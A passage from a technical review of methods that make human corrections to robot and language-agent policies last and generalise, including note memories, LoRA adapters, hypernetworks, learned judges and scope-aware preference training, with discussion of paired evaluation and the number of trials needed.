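Most of the corrections described so far last for only one attempt or apply to only one task. Shi and colleagues made corrections last by fine-tuning the upper level of a robot's two-level control system. Other systems write the corrections down, store them in a small set of weights, or train an evaluator that continues to provide feedback after the person has left.

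### Keeping written notes

*Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (Zha, Cui and colleagues, 2023) describes DROC, a system that stores notes. GPT-4 divides each task into steps and writes a short program for each. The robot arm has no trained control network.

In one example, the robot had to put scissors in a closed drawer and reached for the scissors first. The person said "You should open the drawer first", then gave two small corrections when the gripper missed the handle. GPT-4 decides whether each remark concerns the plan or a movement. For a movement, it also decides which part of the history, if any, the remark depends on. "Keep going" refers to the last movement, while "Move right a little bit" needs no history. The system scales vague distances to the size of the object involved.

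When a step or plan is complete, GPT-4 reviews the exchange and writes down what might be useful again. The update rule is simply

memory ← memory + (task, lesson),

and no weights change. A lesson may be a number, such as how far to pull a drawer, or a sentence, such as that the robot can hold only one thing at a time. The only new data are the person's corrections.

Retrieval determines how far a lesson spreads. For a new task, GPT-4 first picks out earlier tasks with a similar meaning. The system then compares images of the objects and takes the lesson from the closest match. The image comparison matters because "open the drawer" requires one grasp if the drawer has a bar and another if it has a knob. The system can apply lessons about the robot's own limits or the user's preferences to any task, without these filters.

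Zha and colleagues tested DROC with movement corrections on five kinds of task, changing the objects or their positions between rounds. In the first round, DROC needed less than half as many corrections as a system that treated each one as a new instruction. After two rounds, it needed few or none. However, three of the paper's authors gave these corrections, and they knew what the system could understand.

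In DROC's tests of plan corrections, the robot received corrections on one task and then attempted a related one. DROC needed an average of 0 to 0.67 further corrections on the second task, depending on the type of lesson, compared with 1 to 1.5 for a version that saved whole plans without extracting lessons. Each scenario had only three trials.

These are mainly tests of forgetting, because the stored lesson nearly always applied to the new task. The exception was a task in which the robot had to choose between lessons for upright and upside-down cups while the cups' colours also varied. Comparing images helped it choose correctly. Lessons can also go out of date, as "White shelf is full", one of the lessons in the experiments, would if somebody took a book away.

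Other systems turn corrections into reusable code. *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (2026) aims to build functions, such as one for opening doors, that the robot can use in many tasks. The system in *A Few Words Go a Long Way* stores each correction as a short rule or code pattern and gives the language model access to all of them whenever it writes a new policy.

The language model then has to recognise which rules are relevant, and models are not very good at this. *MisleadQA* (2026) asked models whether various passages applied to a question. They accepted 96 to 100% of the passages that applied but rejected only 62% of those that did not, even though the scope was stated in those passages. A model given a long list of old corrections could similarly apply some that are not relevant.

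Notes are also useless to a policy that cannot act on them, which is a problem for VLAs that make little use of words. Bahety and colleagues avoid this problem by using correction programs, which the VLA never has to read. Each program has its own test for when it applies. In the coffee-mug task, success levelled off after eight corrections and did not fall when the researchers added more.

### Training an adapter on nudges

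A correction stored in weights needs no retrieval. The most common kind of adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A layer of a network multiplies its input by a large matrix W. LoRA freezes W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + αBA.

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, B might have eight columns and A might have eight rows. Training then adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million. The factor α sets the strength of the change, as it does in Tcheng and Zhu's adapters.

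The layer uses W′ for every input, so even a small adapter trained on one corner of the table can alter movements everywhere else.

*FlowCorrect* (Welte, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adds a switch to keep corrections from spreading too far. The corrections are physical rather than verbal. While the robot works, a person holds a button on a virtual-reality controller and nudges the arm, and the system records the corrected movement.

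The base policy generates movements from noise in N steps. If x_n is the unfinished movement after n steps and a* is the corrected one, the adapter learns to make the network output

v_n = (a* − x_n) / (1 − n/N).

The target speed v_n is the rate of change that would turn x_n into a* in the time left. Suppose there are four steps, and after two of them the planned height of the hand is 11 centimetres when it should be 8. Half the time is left, so the target speed is −3/0.5 = −6. Each remaining step takes a quarter of the total time and lowers the hand by 1.5 centimetres, which brings it to 8. Training minimises the squared difference between the network's output and v_n, and gives later steps more weight.

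The switch is a second small network, called a gate, that takes the current scene as input. It learns to output 1 if the person corrected any of the next 14 actions and 0 if not. When its output is 0.5 or less, the robot uses the base policy alone. The base policy stays frozen, and the adapter has about 10,000 weights.

Welte and colleagues tested this on a real arm with four tasks, including pouring and inserting a part. For each task, they chose three positions within the training area where the policy usually failed, plus one unfamiliar condition. They recorded ten corrected rollouts for each of these and added five successful rollouts without corrections. This is a lot of data compared with the eight demonstrations each base policy had learned from. The table gives average success rates in percent. "All weights" means further training of the whole policy on the same data.

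| Version | 30 positions across the training area | Corrected positions within it | Corrected unfamiliar condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 49.8 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Adapter with gate | 65.0 | 85.8 | 77.5 |
| Adapter without gate | 54.2 | 69.2 | 75.0 |
| Adapter with gate, no successful rollouts | 55.8 | 80.0 | 87.5 |
| All weights | 57.5 | 90.8 | 95.0 |
| All weights, no successful rollouts | 36.7 | 90.8 | 87.5 |

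Training all the weights fixed more of the corrected cases, but the adapter did better across the whole area. When training on all the weights left out the successful rollouts, the policy still learned the corrections but performed worse than the base policy elsewhere. The adapter also trained faster, taking about 30 minutes compared with 53.

The gate could not always separate one correction from another. In the pick-and-place task, two of the corrected positions were close together but needed nudges in different directions. The adapter tended to apply one position's correction at both, and succeeded in only three of ten attempts at the other position. Training all the weights worked at both positions every time. In the pouring task, the adapter also succeeded in only two of ten attempts with a shorter cup.

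A sentence of feedback could in principle supply the corrected movement. Kwon and colleagues derive a push from the phrase "down, more", and that push produces corrected movements. An adapter trained on them might make the push unnecessary later, but Welte and colleagues did not try this.

### Training an adapter to follow corrections

An adapter can also learn the general skill of responding to corrections. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes one for a robot policy with over two billion parameters. An encoder combines four inputs: a corrective instruction u, the positions of the relevant objects G, the recent history R, and the movement â that the policy was about to make. The result is a list of numbers

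c = E(u, G, R, â),

which changes the policy's activations h halfway through the part of the network that generates movements:

h′ = h + α ⊙ C(h, c).

The symbol ⊙ means that each activation channel has its own strength α. Because c includes the planned movement, the same words can cause different changes in different situations.

The training data come from existing demonstrations. At selected moments, the frozen policy proposes a movement, and a program compares it with what the human demonstrator did next. When the two differ a lot, a vision-language model writes an instruction describing the difference. The encoder and adapter, which together have under 100 million parameters, then learn to turn the policy's proposal into the demonstrator's movement. The researchers limited this data to 39 hours out of 1,950.

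In simulation, the adapter raised the number of completed household tasks from 50 to 63 out of 120, and from 61 to 70 on a second set of 120. Without the corrective instruction, the number completed on the second set was 63. The instruction seems to have helped, but a difference of seven tasks could be due to chance.

The paper also compared ways of delivering a correction. In episodes where the system stepped in, the robot completed the task 43.7% of the time with the adapter, 38.8% when the frozen policy received a reworded instruction, and 45.2% when a program moved the hand geometrically. The episodes differed between methods, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to prefer the adapter to moving the hand directly.

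The paper's most striking results came from a different adapter, which responds to the robot's recent failures and takes no instruction. It produced increases from 14% to 94% and from 8% to 82% at two stages of making coffee on a real robot.

All the weights stay fixed once the robot is in use. The adapter permanently stores how to follow corrections, but not any particular correction. If a person says "Hold it by the handle" today, something other than the adapter has to supply that instruction again tomorrow. The corrections in these experiments came from a model, not from people.

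### Turning feedback into weights

*vSFT* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. The hypernetwork takes feedback as input and produces a LoRA adapter directly, without a training run when the feedback arrives.

The agent is a language model with four billion parameters. It works in two text environments: ALFWorld, where it does household chores with typed commands, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. After a failed attempt, a supervisor model reads the record and writes a diagnosis and some reusable advice. The system adds this to a memory m that holds only the most recent remarks. The hypernetwork H then combines m with the general instructions p and worked examples e to give the agent its new weights:

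θ_new = θ + H(p, e, m).

The base weights θ stay frozen. The agent no longer receives the general instructions, examples or feedback as text, because the adapter is supposed to contain them.

The hypernetwork must first learn this conversion. Wen and colleagues ran the agent with the feedback in its prompt and kept the successful attempts. They then trained the hypernetwork to produce adapters that made the agent take the same actions without the feedback in its prompt. This took 10,712 attempts in ALFWorld and 86,533 in WebShop. An existing hypernetwork, trained to absorb documents, had a success rate near zero without this step.

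With up to ten attempts per task, the agent completed 92.7% of ALFWorld tasks and 49.0% of WebShop tasks. Reflexion, a method that keeps the feedback in the prompt, reached 78.8% and 30.8%. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, reached 84.0% and 44.2%, but this comparison is less fair because the GRPO agent did not get ten attempts with feedback. When Wen and colleagues gave another agent trained by reinforcement learning more chances to retry, adding their method helped it solve only seven more ALFWorld tasks.

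By default, these corrections do not last. Each new adapter replaces the previous one, and old remarks drop out of the memory. To make the changes permanent, Wen and colleagues merged the adapters from many solved tasks into one. The merged adapter improved the agent's first attempts at tasks outside that set. A written summary of the same kind of feedback, placed in the agent's prompt, helped much less. This suggests that updating the weights of a small language model works better than giving it written notes, though the larger GPT-4 used its notes well in Zha and colleagues' experiments.

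Generated adapters can also affect tasks they weren't meant for. Wen and colleagues made one from the ALFWorld instructions and examples and tested it on 13 unrelated tasks with long texts. The average score fell from 44.3 to 38.6. Scores for finding an entry in a long list fell from 54.6 to 12.4, while scores on one set of multiple-choice questions rose from 17.8 to 64.3. Instructions for household tasks should not have changed either score. Removing the adapter after the household task would avoid the problem, but the system would then need to detect when that task was over.

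### A judge that stays behind

Feedback can also train a model to judge the policy's behavior in places the original critic never saw. Zhong, Misra and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models*, using ALFWorld, the science simulator ScienceWorld, and Touchdown, where an agent follows directions through street photographs. A program described each scene in words so that language models could read it.

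The base policy first learned from demonstrations. GPT-4 then read 20-step extracts from the policy's attempts and listed the steps that helped. If the task was to put two candles in a drawer, putting a candle in the drawer counted as helpful, while closing an empty drawer did not. From these lists, a much smaller model f learned to judge single steps. It takes the instruction x, the description v and the action a, and a step counts as good if

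f(yes | x, v, a) > f(no | x, v, a).

In a new environment, the policy makes its own attempts and the judge picks out the good steps. If D_k is the set of good steps from round k, the policy's weights are then trained to minimise

−Σ log π_θ(a | x, v), summed over all the steps in D_1, …, D_k.

The process needs no new demonstrations and no further calls to GPT-4. Zhong and colleagues limited GPT-4's feedback to about 100,000 tokens per benchmark.

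| Policy | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Touchdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 62.6 | 45.8 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4 suggests actions to imitate | 56.0 | 39.0 | 58.0 |
| Judge used in the training environments | 64.1 | 47.1 | 59.7 |
| Judge also used in the new environments, one round | 74.6 | 49.3 | 62.8 |

The table gives the percentage of tasks completed in the new environments. One round of adaptation gained 12.0, 3.5 and 5.3 percentage points over demonstrations alone. GPT-4 was more useful as a critic than as a source of actions, probably because recognising a helpful step is easier than choosing one from a long list.

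The judge stays frozen during adaptation, but each round trains the policy's 770 million parameters further, so this method is much closer to ordinary fine-tuning than the adapters are. The policy also imitates only steps it has already taken, so if it never holds a mug by the handle, the judge has no example of that grip to approve.

No person criticised the agent in the main experiments. A version of the judge that also explained its decisions was nearly as accurate, and the explanations would let a person check those decisions before the policy learned from them. Such checks matter because an error in the judge affects every later round. The judge's decisions agreed with GPT-4's far less in Touchdown (an F1 score of 43.9 out of 100) than in the other two environments (83.7 and 93.2).

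### Teaching a language model where feedback applies

Researchers have studied over-generalisation more directly in language models, where it is easy to test a correction on hundreds of new cases. Many of these models were also trained with reinforcement learning. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) starts from remarks such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss". A model that then drops emojis from every message has applied the remark too broadly.

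Their method, C3PO, turns one sentence of feedback into a training set with three kinds of prompt. For a request that answers to specific Python questions should contain only code, the prompts might be:

- in scope: "Write a basic Queue class in Python."
- near scope: "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?"
- out of scope: "When did the Haitian revolution begin?"

GPT-4 writes the in-scope and near-scope prompts, and the out-of-scope prompts come from an existing collection. The near-scope prompts are the most informative, because they resemble the cases where the feedback applies. Stephan and colleagues used 960 near-scope and 960 out-of-scope prompts for each piece of feedback.

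The original model π₀ answers all the prompts. For each in-scope prompt, it also revises its answer to follow the feedback, which gives a worse answer y⁻ and a better one y⁺. The new model π_θ then trains on

L = L_DPO(in scope) + λ₁L_SFT(out of scope) + λ₂L_SFT(near scope).

The first term uses direct preference optimisation, a way of learning from pairs of answers:

L_DPO = −log σ( log[π_θ(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − log[π_θ(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)] ),

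where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). At the start, the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the bracket is log 4 and the loss falls to 0.22. The other two terms are ordinary imitation, with the original model's own answers as the examples. They teach the new model to go on answering as before wherever the feedback does not apply. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much this counts.

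Stephan and colleagues applied this to Mistral-7B by training a separate LoRA adapter for each of 100 pieces of feedback. In the table, the first score measures how much better the answers followed the feedback where it applied. The second measures how much behaviour changed where the feedback did not apply, so lower is better.

| Method | Where it applies | Where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
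| The same, with reasoning about scope first | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| Imitating the revised answers | 0.470 | 0.269 |
| The same, plus examples outside the scope | 0.367 | 0.133 |
| Preference training alone | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

Unwanted change scored 0.503 when the feedback was put in the prompt and 0.150 with C3PO, a reduction of about 70%. The paper's abstract gives the reduction as 30%, which is closer to the absolute difference of 0.35. With C3PO, however, the model followed the feedback somewhat less well where it applied.

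The paper ranks the methods by giving equal weight to following the feedback and leaving other answers alone, but users may weigh these differently. If following the feedback matters more than about three times as much, the prompt ranks higher on the same figures. A stricter version of C3PO, designed to preserve the original model's full probability distribution outside the feedback's scope, followed the feedback much less well.

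Who decides a correction's scope is a harder question. GPT-4 wrote the in-scope and near-scope prompts and scored most of the answers, so the results show that a model can learn GPT-4's interpretation of the feedback, which may differ from what the person who wrote it meant.

Adapters for different remarks can work together. Stephan and colleagues added together the adapters for each of ten pairs of remarks and found almost no loss on either score. But tests on ten pairs provide little evidence of what would happen after a year of daily corrections, and the results for nearby positions in Welte and colleagues' experiments suggest that some corrections conflict.

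None of these robot experiments used a direct equivalent of C3PO, but the successful rollouts that Welte and colleagues added serve a similar purpose to its out-of-scope prompts. A simulator could also generate near-scope scenes, such as a robot handing over a mug instead of moving it, though each scene would take far longer to run than a text prompt.

### Narrow feedback and missed connections

Later studies of language models have found errors in both directions. Models failed to recognise irrelevant passages in *MisleadQA*, and *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) reports that models did worse when they had to infer a preference from a related one than when the question was about the stated preference. Reminding the models to consider the user's preferences helped several of them.

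*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether an assistant gives a remembered preference too much influence, for example when a recommendation is for other people. An evaluator checks that the answer uses the preference only where it still fits.

Narrower feedback can also do less good. *Curbing Error Propagation in Reasoning Agents via Scoped Arithmetic Feedback* (2026) compared full feedback on a model's calculations with a version that included a fifth as many remarks. Before feedback, the model had 124 right answers and 76 wrong ones. With full feedback, it corrected five wrong answers and spoiled three right ones, for a total of 126 correct. With the narrow version, it corrected one and spoiled none, for a total of 125. These changes are too few to establish which version is better.

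### When lasting feedback means retraining

Some methods make feedback last by training the language model itself on large amounts of it. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) orders these methods by how much of the feedback's wording they keep, from training on complete critiques to reducing each critique to a single score.

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) uses the wording of feedback directly instead of converting it to a score. Its feedback-conditional policy first trains on stored answers paired with comments, learning which kinds of answer go with which kinds of comment. It then improves over further rounds by generating answers and receiving comments on them.

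*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) uses text feedback during training to improve the model's first attempts later, when no feedback is available. One of its two methods trains the model to give, on its first attempt, the kind of answer it gave after feedback. The other also trains it to predict the feedback. Both methods beat the baselines on reasoning, mathematics and writing tasks.

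Each of these methods amounts to substantial retraining. They train a model on many people's comments, and a user who wants to change one behavior with one sentence would need a method that requires less training.

### How widely should one sentence apply?

"Hold it by the handle" has several reasonable readings. The table shows what each reading would lead to, assuming the speaker was worried about heat and spills.

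| New situation | This mug | Anything hot with a handle | Anything with a handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the same hot mug | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Moving a different hot mug | Forgotten | Correct | Correct |
| Moving a hot saucepan | Forgotten | Correct | Correct |
| Moving a cold jug with a loose handle | Correct | Correct | Applied wrongly |
| Handing the same hot mug to a person | Applied wrongly | Applied wrongly | Applied wrongly |

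The middle reading does best, but finding it requires guessing the speaker's reason for the correction. If the speaker was worried about dirty grippers touching the rim, the correction should cover cold mugs too. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* uses a language model to make this kind of guess in its GENERALIZE step. The last row is a problem for all three readings because they differ only in which objects they cover, and in that row the purpose of the movement has changed. Even a system that stores the correction for only one mug may burn someone's fingers.

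The best reading also depends on what each error costs. Suppose the system thinks the correction applies to a new case with probability p. Let F be the cost of failing to apply it when it should, and H the cost of applying it when it shouldn't. Applying it is better on average if

pF > (1 − p)H, or p > H/(F + H).

If forgetting a correction only means that the person has to repeat it, F might be 1. If applying it wrongly could burn someone, H might be 19, and the system should apply the correction only when it is at least 95% likely to be relevant. For "Never touch the blade", F might be 19 and H might be 1. The system should then apply the correction whenever it has more than a 5% chance of being relevant.

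The robot can also ask the person. With p at 0.5 and a loss of 4 for either mistake, applying the correction and ignoring it each have an expected loss of 2. If a short question counts as a loss of 0.5 for the person, asking is better than either, provided the robot remembers the answer.

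## How is the adapted policy compared with the original?

A correction that affects more situations than intended can make a robot fail at things it could do before, and a single success rate doesn't show this. If success rises from 60% to 70%, the correction may have fixed ten attempts in every hundred and made none fail, or fixed thirty and made twenty fail. Researchers can distinguish these cases by running the base policy and the adapted policy from the same starting positions and comparing the results pair by pair.

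Each pair has one of four outcomes:

- rescued, if the base policy fails and the adapted one succeeds;
- kept, if both succeed;
- harmed, if the base policy succeeds and the adapted one fails;
- still failed, if both fail.

Let r, k, h and f be the shares of pairs with these outcomes, so that r + k + h + f = 1. The adapted policy succeeds in r + k of the pairs and the base policy in k + h. The gain is the difference,

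(r + k) − (k + h) = r − h,

or rescue minus harm.

Kwon and colleagues write the same gain in terms of rates. Let p be the base policy's failure rate, ρ the share of its failures that the correction recovers, and β the share of its successes that the correction breaks. Then r = pρ and h = (1 − p)β, so

gain = pρ − (1 − p)β.

When a policy already succeeds on most attempts, corrections have few failures to recover and could break many successes. On the tasks π0.5 had trained on, only 7% of attempts failed. Corrections recovered nearly half of those failures, a gain of just over three percentage points across all attempts. Breaking 3.5% of the successes would have cancelled that gain.

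Kwon and colleagues counted how many successful attempts failed once a correction was added, using one simulated task: putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door. Without a correction, π0.5 succeeded in 41 of 50 attempts. The correction "forward a little, down a little" fixed five of the nine failures but made eight of the 41 successes fail, so the total fell to 38. The formula gives 0.18 × 5/9 − 0.82 × 8/41 = 0.10 − 0.16 = −0.06, a loss of six percentage points.

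In their main simulated results, Kwon and colleagues retried only the attempts that had failed. On the microwave task, this method would have shown successes rising from 41 of 50 attempts (82%) to 46 (92%), because 5 of the failed attempts succeeded when retried with the correction. When the correction was used on every attempt, the success rate was 76%. Retrying only the failures is reasonable if the robot will use the correction only after it has failed, but misleading if it will use the correction on every attempt. Their real arm used the correction on every attempt, and in that experiment they counted every trial.

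Even the loss of three may be due to chance. If every attempt had the same 82% chance of success, running the same policy again would turn about seven of the 41 successes into failures. If the correction made no difference, each of the 13 changed pairs would be equally likely to be a rescue or a harm, and a split at least as uneven as eight to five would occur more than half the time. The example shows how retrying only failures can mislead, but it does not establish that this correction was harmful.

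### A comparison with 1,800 pairs

Huang and colleagues made the fullest comparison of this kind, though their editors learned from reward rather than speech. The base policy, a version of OpenVLA-OFT, had been trained on all 130 LIBERO tasks. The researchers trained the editors on 112 of these tasks and tested them on the other 18, with two runs from each of 50 starting positions per task.

The comparison covers three editor designs. The first replaces the base policy's action with a new one, and the second adds a correction to that action. Training penalises both for departing from the base policy. The third also adds a correction, but with a fixed limit on its size and no penalty. The table gives percentages of all pairs, and its last row shows the results of running the unchanged base policy again.

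| Second run | Rescued | Kept | Harmed | Still failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New action, with penalty | 40.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 36.2 | 57.6 |
| Added correction, with penalty | 35.2 | 18.4 | 4.9 | 41.4 | 53.7 |
| Added correction, with fixed limit | 36.8 | 13.2 | 10.2 | 39.8 | 50.0 |
| Base policy again | 2.2 | 21.4 | 2.0 | 74.4 | 23.6 |

The base policy succeeded in 23.3% of attempts, so all three editors helped a great deal on tasks they had never practised. They also turned successes into failures in 4.9 to 10.2% of attempts, well above the 2.0% that chance alone produced. The lowest rate is small only because the base policy had few successes to lose. Of its 420 successes, the least harmful editor lost 88, or 21%, and the editor with the fixed limit lost about 44%.

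The measured gain also depends on which version of the original policy is used for comparison. Huang and colleagues had the policy execute five actions between observations, both with and without an editor. OpenVLA-OFT normally executes eight, and at that setting it succeeded in 41.2% of attempts without an editor. The success rates with editors were still 7.2 to 16.6 percentage points higher, but that is no more than about half of the gain over the five-action version.

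The editors' effect varied with how often the base policy already completed a task. On the nine tasks that it almost never completed, the editors raised the success rate by 31 to 42 points and did almost no harm. On the five that it completed at least half the time, the two editors trained with a penalty raised the rate by 15 to 18 points, while the third lowered it by two. On one of these five tasks, putting a wine bottle on a cabinet, the base policy succeeded 55% of the time, and two of the editors cut this to between 22 and 24%.

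Huang and colleagues also tried applying only half of each correction. Harm fell for all three editors, from 11.5% to 5.6% with the fixed limit, and success rose by 3.4 to 8.9 points. Applying only a quarter of each correction gave all three lower success than applying half. A system can also reduce harm by not intervening, as Jeong and colleagues' system does using a calibrated threshold.

The editors received the task instruction as an input but hardly used it. When Huang and colleagues gave them the instruction for a different task, while the base policy kept the right one, the corrections changed by an average of 0.03 to 0.05% of their size. Success changed by at most 1.7 points, a difference that could be due to chance. By contrast, freezing the editors' camera images at the first frame lowered success by 10.7 to 16.1 points. A method that takes language as input can therefore improve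 a policy while making little use of the language.

All these experiments were in simulation, and the final results come from one training run per design. In shorter runs, changing only the random seed lowered the fixed-limit editor's success by 12 points, so the exact ranking of the designs is less certain than the overall pattern.

### Other explanations for an improvement

A robot may do better after someone gives it spoken feedback for reasons other than the feedback itself. Each of these comparisons tests a different explanation for the improvement.

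| Comparison | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The same number of plain retries | Another attempt would have worked anyway |
| A fixed offset, the same in every situation | The robot needed one constant adjustment, whatever the scene or the sentence |
| An irrelevant or mistaken sentence | Any extra text changes the behaviour, whatever it means |
| Buttons, a joystick or a form | The information helped, and the language was just one way to enter it |
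| Tasks the policy could already do | The improvement came at the expense of old skills |
| The same amount of human time, used differently | The person could have achieved as much by other means |

Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that, besides plain retries, they did not try a constant offset or a structured form. The comparison must also allow as many plain retries as corrected attempts. They revised a sentence if the robot still failed, so some corrections had several chances to succeed. If each plain retry succeeded independently at the 28.2% rate of Park and colleagues' retries, three would turn 1 − 0.718³, or 63%, of failures into successes.

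Huang and colleagues tested a fixed offset by averaging each editor's corrections over the practice tasks and applying that average everywhere, regardless of what the robot saw. For the editor with the fixed limit, this lowered success by only 3.2 points, which could be chance, so most of its improvement needed no understanding of the scene. Success fell by 12.0 and 18.1 points for the other two editors. The same test would be informative for Kwon and colleagues' real arm, which failed because they had moved its base. A constant adjustment might have restored much of its performance, in which case the feedback sentence would have been useful mainly as a convenient way to find that adjustment.

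A form would be an especially fair comparison for Kwon and colleagues' method, which uses a language model to break down a person's written sentence. With a form, the person could enter the direction, size and timing directly, with no risk of the model misreading them. If the form worked as well, speech might still be faster or more pleasant, but researchers would have to measure that separately.

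*Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (2026) provides a model for comparing interfaces, though none of the ones it tests uses speech. Each comparison starts with the same base policy and the same number of rollouts. People correct the robot with a keyboard, a virtual-reality controller or a second arm that moves together with the robot's. The researchers then fine-tune a separate copy of the policy on each set of corrections and report how long the corrections took to collect. The second arm was fastest on both real tasks, with a bigger lead on the one that required more precision. Adding a group that gives spoken corrections would show whether speech saves time or only feels more natural to use.

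An adapted policy needs to be tested on old tasks too, because it can do well on the tasks used to adapt it and still fail on others. When Huang and colleagues trained an editor with the fixed limit on only two tasks, it succeeded in 93.5% of attempts on those tasks and 1.0% of attempts on the 18 others. In a different simulator, with a two-armed robot, an editor trained on four tasks raised success on them from 74.6% to 84.1% but lowered it on 12 other tasks from 71.0% to 25.2%.

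### What happens when the sentence is wrong?

The clearest way to test whether a policy uses a sentence is to reverse the sentence. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *RoboThink* with a policy built on a video-generating model. They added a small unknown offset to every movement command, so the hand kept drifting to one side. Claude Opus 5.5 compared the commanded movements with the actual ones and wrote feedback such as "push right, slightly".

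Appending this feedback to the instruction lowered the policy's success from 42% to 16% when the offset was random. The policy reacted to the presence of the feedback but not its content, and moved the same way when given the opposite feedback.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the policy's movement generator to read feedback. Half of the time, they replaced the feedback sentence with one about a different offset and changed the target movement to match. Because the same scene appeared with different sentences and different correct movements, the policy could fit the data only by reading the sentence. Afterward, the opposite sentence produced the opposite movement, and correct feedback gave 84% success on tasks held out from the feedback training. None of the feedback came from people, but the same reversal would work with people's sentences.

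*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) turns a related test into a single number. The researchers put the policy in the scene of one task, give it the instruction for another, and record how often it completes the scene's original task anyway:

language share = (success with the correct instruction − success with the wrong one) / success with the correct instruction.

A share of 100% means that the policy never does the task without the right words, and 0% means that the words make no difference. On six tasks from LIBERO's Object suite, the robot was given a wrong instruction that it could have carried out. OpenVLA-OFT still did the original task 96.0% of the time, a share of 1%, while the older OpenVLA did so 2.0% of the time, a share of 98%. On the Goal suite, OpenVLA-OFT's share was 100%, so the share depends on the tasks as well as the policy.

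Applying the same formula to Park and colleagues' results, with reversed corrections in place of wrong instructions, gives a share of only about 8%.

When an instruction names an object that isn't there, the right response may be not to move. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) points out that earlier studies did not report how often a policy refrains from starting. In one test it describes, researchers changed the object named in the instruction, but four policies still went to the original object in 86.5 to 98.3% of trials. It may also be hard to stop such a policy by telling it that it has the wrong object.

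Wrong sentences also test safety, where the best result is the smallest possible drop in the robot's performance when a person makes a mistake. Xi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Embodied Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave their agents irrelevant or misleading feedback at every step. The agents did about as well as ones trained without any language, so the bad feedback removed the benefit of language but did no further damage. A policy that ignored all feedback would also pass this test, so the result is reassuring only because the agents did better with correct feedback, which shows that they used it.

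An agent can do even better if it checks doubtful corrections. According to Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Yield*, research on correcting robots usually studies whether robots can use corrections, not whether they should trust them. They built pairs of true and false corrections in ALFWorld, the text-based household simulator. The two corrections in each pair come at the same moment in the same task but name different places for the same object. The agent can accept the correction, reject it, go and look, or ask the speaker.

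In one example, the agent needs a saltshaker and the person wrongly says it is in a cabinet. Before looking, the agent assigns the claim a 50% chance of being true. A mistake carries a penalty of 1, so accepting and rejecting the correction each have an expected penalty of 0.5. The penalty is 0.25 for asking and 0.10 for looking, so the agent opens the cabinet, finds no saltshaker and rejects the correction.

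Every method that Cheng and colleagues tested completed every task, so they can be compared only by how many actions and questions they needed. An agent that used past games to estimate objects' usual locations needed less checking than one that treated all locations as equally likely, and this held in a second set of 308 cases. Its advantage over an agent that had the same estimates and could ask questions but not look was too uncertain to support a conclusion. The speakers were simulated, and the agents received text listing exactly what each cabinet contained, which a robot's camera would not provide.

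### How many trials are enough?

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Binary Success* that tests on real robot arms are often limited to between 10 and 60 trials, and that many papers don't report whether their comparisons are statistically valid.

Suppose a corrected robot succeeds in eight of ten trials. The exact 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 44% to 97%. If the true rate were at the lower end, the robot would have only a 2.5% chance of eight or more successes in ten trials. If it were at the upper end, the robot would have only a 2.5% chance of eight or fewer. The robot's true success rate could therefore still be 50%.

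The usual shortcut for a confidence interval, adding and subtracting two standard errors, fails when the success rate is near 0 or 100%. After 20 successes in 20 trials, it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the policy can't fail. The exact method solves q²⁰ = 0.025 for the success rate q, which gives a lower limit of 83.2%, the figure in the survey *Physical AI* (2026).

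Comparing two policies takes more trials than measuring one. For success rates p₁ and p₂, a common approximation for the number of trials per policy is

n ≈ 7.85 [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where 7.85 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing 60% from 70% takes about 353 trials per policy by this formula, and *Physical AI* gives 356. Distinguishing 50% from 90% takes only about 17. A sentence that repairs a nearly useless policy can show its value in a small experiment, while one that slightly improves a decent policy cannot.

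Pairing can considerably reduce the number of runs needed, because only rescued and harmed pairs carry information about the difference between the policies. The number of pairs needed is approximately 7.85(r + h)/(r − h)², where r and h are the fractions of pairs rescued and harmed. If success rises from 60% to 70% because 12% of pairs are rescued and 2% are harmed, about 110 pairs are enough. If 28% are rescued and 18% are harmed, as would happen with unrelated runs, about 360 pairs are needed and pairing has no benefit. Pairing helps most when the starting position largely determines whether the base policy succeeds.

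These formulas assume independent trials, but trials that share an operator, a set-up or a sentence may succeed or fail together. Kwon and colleagues' 30 successes in 30 trials came from three runs of ten, with at most one sentence per run. If the trials were independent, the formulas would put the true success rate at 88% or higher. But no more than three sentences were tested, so the result is much weaker evidence of how well another person's sentence would work. Choosing the wording on some starting positions and testing it on others also helps, because when someone revises a sentence until it works, the final success may just be luck.

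Researchers who check the results after every trial and stop when they look good will find improvements that don't exist. Sequential tests allow for this. Snyder and colleagues' test keeps a running measure of evidence, X, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials, it becomes

X × (1 + ξ(s_adapted − s_base)),

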